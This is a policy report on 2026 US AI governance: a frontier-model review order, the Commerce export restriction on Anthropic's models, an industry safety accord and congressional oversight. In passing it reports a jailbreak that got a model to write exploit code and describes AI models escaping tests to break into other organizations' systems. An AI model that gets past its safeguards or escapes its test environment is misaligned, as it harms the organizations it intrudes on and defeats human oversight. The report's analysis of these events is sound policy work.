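CISA's directive is the easiest of these results to evaluate. It requires civilian agencies to fix software flaws according to how dangerous they are, in some cases within three days. Agencies have 180 days to meet the new deadlines, ExecutiveGov reported, so that period ends around December 7. The directive binds federal agencies because Congress gave DHS power over their cybersecurity, but it does not bind private hospitals or water companies.

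The order's most direct commitment to small operators is its instruction that CISA help them obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate." The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But the White House (2026) announcement of Gold Eagle identified no small operator that had received such a model. It described a system for sharing information about flaws, which is useful but does not give a hospital the means to search its own network.

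On June 5 Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11) on the government's use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff and to ensure that the systems are reliable and controllable. It also directs the defense and energy secretaries and intelligence leaders to help companies protect data centers and advanced AI technology. Together, the order and the memorandum make the national security agencies both examiners and major customers of the same developers. This could help the agencies understand the models better, but it could also make developers reluctant to refuse an examination.

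### How it differs from the 2023 order

The White House says it cooperates with industry, in contrast to Biden's "top-down regulatory approach." The two orders do differ sharply in what they require, but neither authorizes officials to block a model's release.

| | Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Trump's Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Defense Production Act for reports on AI models, and an emergency powers law for reports on foreign cloud customers | The president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law |
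| Scope | Many AI risks, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, as well as workers' rights | Mainly cybersecurity |
| Models affected | Initially, those trained with more computing power than a published threshold | Those with cyber abilities above a classified threshold |
| Duties on developers | Report training plans, security measures and red-team results | None |
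| Infrastructure operators | Voluntary guidelines, with an instruction to move toward making them mandatory | Voluntary access to tools and the clearinghouse |
| Privacy | One of the order's subjects | No provision on personal privacy |

The 2026 order relies on direct tests of a model's abilities, which meets one of the main objections to Biden's computing threshold. But its narrow focus leaves a different gap, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI could still test that model under its separate agreements.

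The new order also invites developers to let the government examine their models directly, which would reveal more than the test results Biden required. But developers can decline, and they do not even have to disclose that they have built a potentially covered model.

The review is voluntary partly because of legal limits. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have required permits for new models without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. A reporting requirement might have been easier to defend, since the Defense Production Act was still available, so his decision not to impose one was also a policy choice.

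The order's confidentiality rules protect developers that hand over models but do not address what agencies should do with personal information they find while testing a model or investigating a flaw. The order directs prosecutors to prioritize identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud involving AI, but laws against these crimes mostly help after someone has misused a system or stolen data. Wiley Rein advises companies considering Gold Eagle to review privacy safeguards with their lawyers before sharing information.

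### The case for a voluntary system

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the voluntary approach the day after Trump signed the order, FedScoop reported. The White House argues that private companies lead the world in AI and that the government should work with them without imposing unnecessary rules.

Speed is another argument in the order's favor. The administration announced a clearinghouse in six weeks and finished a framework in about two months. Biden's reporting rule never got past the proposal stage in almost 15 months. A voluntary system can also change faster than a regulation. But some of this speed came from leaving out binding duties, and an unpublished framework is easier to finish than one that must go through public comment.

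Supporters can also point to the small number of companies involved. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all cooperate, the government will see most of the leading American models. Their comments on the draft framework suggest they were willing to engage with it, but did not commit them to submitting every model.

The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow. The order offers no remedy for either problem. Chinese developers are also unlikely to take part, since they have little reason to show unreleased models to the NSA. Once one of them publishes a model for anyone to download, attackers can use it even if every American model has been reviewed.

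### Money, leadership and access

The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The administration says Gold Eagle uses existing authorities and resources. Reusing VINCE probably saved time and money, but someone still has to review the reports. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center lacked enough funded analysts for a program of this size. She warned that without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months.

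The choice of the Treasury to lead the clearinghouse has drawn particular criticism. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, said Congress had assigned this role to CISA and the government should restore CISA's staff and relationships with industry. Moussouris said software makers and researchers trust CISA and the CERT Coordination Center more than the Treasury, which has never specialized in this work.

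The Treasury's role makes some sense because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. CISA says it also helps run Gold Eagle. But experience with banks gives the Treasury little expertise in pump controllers or hospital equipment, and CISA's participation does not settle who is responsible if agencies disagree. SC Media reported that when Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not said which agency would oversee its daily operations.

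Critics also question whether the government needs a new clearinghouse. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have each started their own projects to coordinate repairs, and Stamos thinks the private sector is already doing the job well. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, nevertheless sees a useful role for the government in telling operators about flaws and what to do about them. Officials may know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, which private projects often don't.

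Collecting so many unrepaired flaws in one place creates a security risk. Moussouris called the database a "juicy target," and the Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about sensitive model details held by the government. Faster repairs would reduce the risk because a stolen report is much less useful once operators have installed the patch. The shortage of analysts therefore increases the risk by delaying repairs.

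Access to the models may also be uneven. A large bank is an obvious choice for a trusted partner because it has security staff and contacts at AI companies, while a rural hospital has neither and may need more help. The order's supporters can reply that it explicitly tells CISA to help rural hospitals and other small operators, and that giving everyone a powerful hacking tool at once would also help attackers. But the public cannot check whether officials balance these concerns fairly while the selection rules remain secret.

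### What happens after 30 days

The order does not specify what happens if the review ends and the government still considers a model dangerous. It bars reading the framework as a licensing system, which suggests that the developer may release the model anyway. However, the order preserves any powers that agencies have under other laws, so an agency could try to use those to stop the release.

Informal government pressure affected the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the framework was finished. At the government's request, the company limited the model to a small group of partners on June 26. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on July 8, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

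The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that such requests amount to licensing because companies fear what will happen if they refuse. Two weeks before OpenAI limited its launch, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models. The Brennan Center (2026) suggests that the Anthropic restriction may preview how the administration will regulate AI. The timing makes it plausible that OpenAI feared retaliation, but it does not prove that OpenAI agreed for that reason. OpenAI may also have wanted to give defenders more time to use the model first.

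The administration can answer that it made a request and the company accepted it, as a voluntary system allows. That answer would be more convincing if the framework were public and clearly stated that refusal carries no penalty. Just Security expects courts to reject a permit requirement that has no basis in statute, but courts cannot do so if companies comply without suing.

The order states that it creates no legal rights enforceable against the government. A developer that sued therefore could not rely on the order alone to make officials finish within 30 days, protect its information or honor the promise not to require a license. It would need a contract or another law that provides those protections.

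## The June 2026 export restriction on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. The department acted under an export-control law that Congress passed in 2018. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide. The US government had never enforced export controls this way before, as Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

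### From launch to shutdown in three days

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, to block requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. According to the think tank CEPA, the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the US government had approved the launch.

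Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

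Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic now needed a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The license requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal charges if Anthropic disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours and left its other models running.

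### The negotiations and their terms

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day at first. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restriction. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down, The Next Web (2026) reported.

Lutnick partly eased the restriction on June 26, citing "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. He allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on the evening of June 30, 18 days after the shutdown, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable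 5* (2026).

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. It also offered the government earlier access to major new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing it and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

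Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Lutnick said publicly his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5." This is the role of a licensing authority, which approves a product before its maker may sell it.

### How a conversation in Ohio can become an export

Export controls can reach people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company in Ohio gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer there on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada, although nothing has crossed the border. The rule does not cover recipients who are citizens or lawful permanent residents. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code to the foreign national.

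A foreign employee of Anthropic who handles a model's weights has access to the technology, but someone who only types questions and reads the answers never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked the power to restrict it.

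Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to release because a rival can use distillation, asking the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. According to the Harvard essay, this argument is unlikely to succeed. The deemed export rule already exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from it.

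Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers Commerce a better argument, which is that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But that would justify cutting off every foreign user only if Fable 5's safeguards could not reliably block those answers, and the two sides disagree about whether they can.

One of the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. BIS can impose this requirement by writing privately to a single company. It has often sent similar letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to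 the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in every country, including allies, and Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for that.

The other provision, section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also lets Commerce act by informing a single company. But it applies to technologies that several agencies have identified together, in a process that must include a public comment period. In a June 18 letter, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed that process (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

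Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the restriction had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). His answer is reasonable for the military intelligence regulation but poor for section 4817, because Congress wrote the interagency process into that statute.

### Little notice, few reasons and a weak appeal

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most agencies must invite comments on new rules, explain their decisions and defend them in court. In the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), Congress exempted export controls from nearly all of these requirements, including the act's sections on judicial review. Commerce could therefore restrict Anthropic by written notice, without warning. The military intelligence regulation requires officials to find an unacceptable risk but does not require them to show the company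 their evidence.

In his letter, Lutnick stated the legal finding that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, but he did not explain how. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

Anthropic could have applied for a license, but BIS reviews applications under that regulation with a presumption of denial. Under BIS's general appeal procedure, described in its *Appeals and Judicial Review*, a company can ask the under secretary to reconsider, and the appeal must arrive within 45 days of the notice. Anthropic would have been asking Kessler, the under secretary, to overrule his superior, Lutnick.

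Despite the exemption, a company can still argue in court that Commerce exceeded its statutory authority, as Legion did. Commerce lifted the restriction a week after Legion sued, which left no active order for the court to block. Congress also oversees Commerce's use of section 4817 by requiring it to report to eight committees at least every 180 days, but a restriction that lasts 18 days can end long before the report arrives.

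### What the government feared and what Anthropic found

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner both sides trusted had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon usable. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" that had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

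Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave access only to routine defensive work. The company then tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tried could reproduce the exploit code. The eight included Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and much less capable model, and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. If these results are right, restricting Fable 5 could not have kept this ability from Chinese military intelligence.

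Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and it did not mention the exploit code in its first statement. But it described its tests, while the government published no evidence for outsiders to check. Kessler told the House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the body that does such work. But according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It is hard to see how that finding could have justified the shutdown, though CAISI may have reached it only afterward.

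The government had a stronger argument about future risk. Only safeguards keep Fable 5's public users from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of those abilities. Officials who had just learned of a small breach could reasonably fear a larger one. The jailbreak is a weaker explanation for why Commerce also restricted Mythos 5, which only selected defenders could use.

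Some observers suspected that the export restriction was retaliation against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the blacklisting unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center. The administration's allies deny that the dispute influenced the export restriction, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the restriction. None of this proves a political motive, but the suspicion is harder to dismiss because the Commerce Department published no standard that applied to every developer.

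### What the shutdown cost defenders

An electric company in the Glasswing program that was using Mythos 5 to check its control software would have lost access to it for at least two weeks, without warning. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who called the restriction an "own goal" for national defense.

The company could still have used Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. According to Anthropic, those models could do everything described in the Amazon report, so operators probably lost little in routine work. They lost more if they needed Mythos 5 to find flaws that weaker models miss. No one has publicly linked a successful attack on infrastructure to the shutdown.

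The partial restoration on June 26 gave priority to American organizations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure." Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for access on June 30. Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases but more often wrongly flags ordinary coding and debugging as hacking. An engineer repairing a utility's software may find the restored model less helpful than the original.

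Operators had no part in the talks and no right to advance notice. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that contracts often give customers credits for short outages and let them cancel after long ones, but that an 18-day suspension falls between the two. The firm advises customers to have their contracts cover government shutdowns and to ensure they can switch to another model.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

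OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, which involved no export order, came on the same day that Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. OpenAI had already shown the government what the model could do, and it told officials which partners were taking part. The company called the arrangement a "short-term step" toward a repeatable process for future releases.

The 12-day wait for GPT-5.6's broad release did much less damage than the Anthropic shutdown because nobody yet depended on the model. But in July Kessler openly linked voluntary cooperation to the threat of export controls, saying companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if developers did not cooperate.

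### The five senators' letter

On August 3, five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They conceded that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns" but objected to how it had acted (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They also argued that the executive must keep Congress fully informed when it uses power Congress has delegated.

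Their nine questions cover five subjects.

| Subject | Questions | What the senators asked |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | 1 and 6 | How do officials decide to restrict a model or lift a restriction, and how do they distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger? |
| Legal powers | 2 and 7 | Which laws permit restrictions, including on foreigners inside the United States? What authority supports changes that officials request informally, and how do they record those requests? |
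| Decision-makers | 3 and 4 | Which agencies and officials are responsible, and can independent experts take part in the testing? |
| Companies' rights | 5 | What notice, deadlines, chance to present evidence and appeal does a company get? |
| Consequences | 8 and 9 | How will officials protect access for infrastructure operators, allies and other legitimate users, and could restrictions drive customers to Chinese models? |

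Question 7 is the most probing because it would cover a request like the one made to OpenAI, which produced no public order to challenge. Question 5 addresses the main gap in the June 30 terms.

The senators supported their warning about Chinese models with two weak examples. They noted that a Chinese AI developer's share price roughly doubled after the shutdown, but it could have risen for other reasons. They also noted that after OpenAI's escaped models broke into a company in July, the company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models refused too many requests. That shows a drawback of strict safeguards, but Commerce had already lifted the export restriction by then.

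The senators called for a statute that would create a public and lasting system for evaluating frontier models while letting the government act quickly against genuine risks. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The administration does not appear to have published a reply.

### Acting early without acting in secret

Export controls let the Commerce Department cut off a model three days after its launch, while an ordinary regulation can take months or years. Early action is more useful when a developer keeps the model on its own servers, because officials can still stop people from using it. They cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

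In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argues that officials can do harm by waiting or by overreacting. Too little control lets dangerous technology reach hostile countries, while too much cuts the revenue American companies need for their next products and encourages buyers to look abroad. He cites night vision equipment and commercial satellites as earlier cases of excessive control.

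But the need for speed does not justify most of the secrecy. Commerce could have sent the same letter on June 12 and published its reasons a week later, leaving out the details of the jailbreak until Anthropic had fixed it. Operators would then have known what might trigger another shutdown. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified which abilities concern it, the bureau could publish a control in an existing category for newly restricted items, so that every developer faces the same threshold.

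On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should have the power to block dangerous models, under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

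## The September 2026 White House accord with AI companies

President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, three months after the Commerce Department lifted its restriction on Anthropic. In this short set of AI safety promises, each company agreed to check its own models, bring in an outside evaluator and have its board of directors supervise the work. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties.

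The signing followed what *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) said Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test and then entered other organizations' systems. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar escapes. Some technology executives wanted to slow development, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that Trump still opposed regulation and that Congress was far from a consensus.

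### The four layers

Trump signed the accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported the accord's terms in detail.

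Under the accord, each company must monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and once customers are using them. This monitoring must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team confirms that the controls work and that any faults are fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from all of these groups and ensures that the company corrects the problems they find.

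Large banks manage financial risk in much the same way, with internal checks, outside auditors and a board committee. Under the accord, the outside evaluator judges whether the company's controls work, not whether a model is safe enough to release. None of the four layers expressly gives anyone the power to stop a release.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. According to the document, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The signatories promised to carry out the checks whether or not a law required them, but they did not endorse a bill or set a date for seeking one.

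### What happens if a company breaks the accord

The reported terms include no penalty, and Trump called the accord "morally binding." A company that skipped its outside audit would risk embarrassment and perhaps lost customers, but not a fine under the accord.

Trump also suggested that a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name someone within days to oversee the agreement, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Neither role appears in the reported terms. Without a statute, these overseers could ask a company for its audit reports but could not require it to provide them.

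Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, so it could pursue a developer that advertised audits it never commissioned. The Commerce Department still has the export controls it used in June, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs them, had already linked their use to whether companies cooperate. But the accord does not say that breaking a promise would trigger either response.

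### No specific protection for critical infrastructure

The reported terms do not mention power, water, hospitals, banks or critical infrastructure as a whole. The most relevant term is the promise that models will not hack into other systems. If a model escaped from a test and reached a water company's pump controls, its developer would have broken that promise, and the developer's board committee would have to ensure the fault was fixed. The accord would not require the developer to warn the water company or pay for the damage.

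The accord also offers infrastructure operators no tools for defending themselves. Executive Order 14409 at least directs CISA to help small utilities and rural hospitals obtain such tools. The accord also doesn't address the danger that an operator's own AI system gives bad advice or misreads a sensor, unless the fault lies in something the developer monitors.

### The order that renamed AI

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434 (Mills, 2026, *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence." Agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

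The order changes very little else. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order defines super intelligence as whatever US law already defines as AI, and that it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in statute. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) confirms that existing legal definitions stay the same for now.

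The accord concerns safety but has no legal force. It is easy to confuse with the executive order, which binds federal agencies but concerns only vocabulary. Stanciuc described the accord's signed pages as part of the order, while Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, correctly reported them as separate.

### How it compares with earlier agreements

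The Biden administration had also tried voluntary promises. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their models before release, with outside experts doing some of the testing. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments, protect unreleased model weights from theft, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish reports on their systems' capabilities and limits. The tests were to consider whether a model could help find and exploit software flaws or control physical systems, which is more directly relevant to a power station than anything in the 2026 accord. *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* reported that eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined in September 2023.

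Under the Commerce Department's testing agreements with five developers, by contrast, government staff examine the models. The newsletter Superintelligence reported that on the day Microsoft signed its agreement, it also signed a parallel, deliberately broader one with Britain's AI Security Institute.

| | 2023 commitments | Commerce testing agreements | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 by September 2023 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
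| Who does the checking | Company staff and outside experts | Government testers at CAISI | An internal team, an outside evaluator and a board committee |
| Main subject of the checks | The model | The model | The company's controls |
| Who learns the results | The public, through company reports on abilities and limits | The government, which need not publish them | The company's board |

The accord's provisions on corporate structure are stronger than those in the 2023 commitments. The board committee is meant to ensure that someone senior reads the results of model tests, since a promise to test can otherwise fail unnoticed. The accord is weaker on openness because it drops the promises to inform governments and publish reports.

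The 2023 signatories intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed a law that would replace the commitments, so they arguably still apply to the five 2026 signatories that made them. xAI had not joined the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had, but neither signed the 2026 accord.

A company could comply with the accord and still refuse to let the government see a new model. The testing agreements partly fill that gap, but they are also voluntary, and Meta and Nvidia were not among the five developers that had reached them by May.

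### The case for self-policing

Trump presented the accord as proof that the industry could govern itself. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters, and said the companies "understand that they have to self-police." He also predicted that "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). That prediction goes further than the accord, in which the companies agreed to meet and discuss standards but not to inspect one another. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quoted Trump calling the agreement "almost like a constitution, in a way."

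Before the meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the new safeguards, "I hope it's voluntary," and explained that the companies "see the handwriting on the wall" and want to reassure investors, customers and the public, according to *Mike Johnson Hopes AI Guardrails Are 'Voluntary'* (Political Wire, 2026). *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reported that he had warned two weeks earlier that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI. He also wanted to resist "Congress jumping in and imposing some sort of emergency moratorium," according to *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026).

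After the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson called the gathering one of the most historic ever (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that he promised "steady hands" but no legislation. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

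Investors may push companies to be careful. Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions," Basu reported. But commercial pressure can also make companies less careful. On the day of the signing, OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more independent, and The New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models first broke into other organizations' networks. If that report is right, people at OpenAI noticed the danger but lacked the power to make executives act. A strong board committee might have helped, unless it relied on those executives for its information.

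Johnson's point about China is more persuasive against a moratorium than against a law requiring these four layers. The companies say they will pay for the audits anyway, so a law requiring the same audits would cost them little extra unless they broke their word. There is still a reasonable case for waiting, because nobody has much experience auditing frontier models, and companies can revise a voluntary standard in weeks, while Congress might leave a poorly written law in place for years.

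### What critics and signatories want added

In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The reported terms support his objection, since they do not specify how to measure whether a company's controls are "robust" or what would make an evaluator independent. A company could choose a friendly evaluator, limit what the evaluator may examine, and still truthfully say that it had followed the accord.

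The evaluators in the accord have no regulator equivalent to the one for financial auditors. Federal law requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to have their accounts audited independently, and a national board sets standards for the auditors and can punish bad work. The board committee's independence may also be limited in practice. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and so can decide who sits on the board that is supposed to oversee the company's AI.

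Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start." Rugaber and colleagues reported him saying that the technology "has very real risks" and that "how we address those risks is still under discussion." Amodei later proposed binding legislation. Zuckerberg also called the accord "a start," according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), but he was describing something the whole industry could accept and add to. The phrase alone therefore does not show that a signatory wants a law.

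Critics said much the same in 2023 about AI companies' earlier promises, which, like the 2026 accord, were voluntary. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called those promises "only a first step" and asked for enforceable requirements, according to Common Dreams.

Supporters of limited government responded more favorably. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as in many ways a positive step, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

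### How anyone would know whether companies comply

The reported terms set no deadline, so a company that has not yet hired an evaluator has not clearly broken its promise. They also do not require anyone to publish an audit, so outsiders learn about compliance only when a company or its evaluator chooses to disclose it. In mid-October, Londono described the accord as charting "a path" toward a standard, which suggests that much of the detail was still to come.

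Outside testing alone would be weak evidence that the accord had changed anything, because four of the six signatories already had testing agreements with CAISI. A published report in which an evaluator found a fault in a company's monitoring, followed by an account of how the board had it fixed, would be much stronger evidence. The number of escaped models is harder to interpret, because a company that improves its monitoring may at first detect and report more incidents.

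## How Congress oversees the executive without passing a law

The September accord lets companies keep their audits private, and by mid-October the White House still had not published its framework for testing new models. Congress can seek information on both without passing a law. Congressional oversight means monitoring the executive through hearings, letters, subpoenas, audits and control of funds, and committees can use several of these on private companies too. In 2026 members of both parties asked many questions about AI and infrastructure, but mostly in letters, which recipients don't have to answer.

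### What each tool can force

| Tool | Who controls it | What it can force | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing | The recipient can ignore it |
| Briefing | Whoever agrees to give it | Usually nothing | Most take place in private, without an oath |
| Hearing | The committee chair, who belongs to the majority party | Truthful answers from anyone who testifies | An invited witness can decline to come |
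| Subpoena | A committee majority, or the chair where committee rules allow it | Testimony and documents | The executive can resist for years |
| GAO audit | GAO, often at the request of committee leaders from either party | Access to agency records | Agencies can leave recommendations undone |
| Appropriations | Both chambers and the president | Limits and conditions on spending | Congress must agree on a spending law |
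| Senate confirmation | The Senate majority | A vote before a nominee takes office | Acting officials and most White House advisers need no vote |

Subpoenas work better on companies than on the executive. An AI developer cannot claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal advice confidential. Anyone who defies a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case, and it has long declined to prosecute officials who withhold information on the president's instructions. The House can sue instead, but that is slow. It subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not get his testimony until June 2021.

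When GAO audited the AI risk assessments for each infrastructure sector, its auditors could read documents that the public has never seen. But they could only recommend a remedy, and DHS has since delayed it.

Although spending bills are laws, Congress has to pass them every year anyway, so members also use them to steer agencies. In January 2024, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and three colleagues from both parties asked the Senate Appropriations Committee for $10 million to establish the US AI Safety Institute, according to Young's *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024). The Commerce Department had created the institute without a statute, so funding was one of the few direct ways Congress could influence it.

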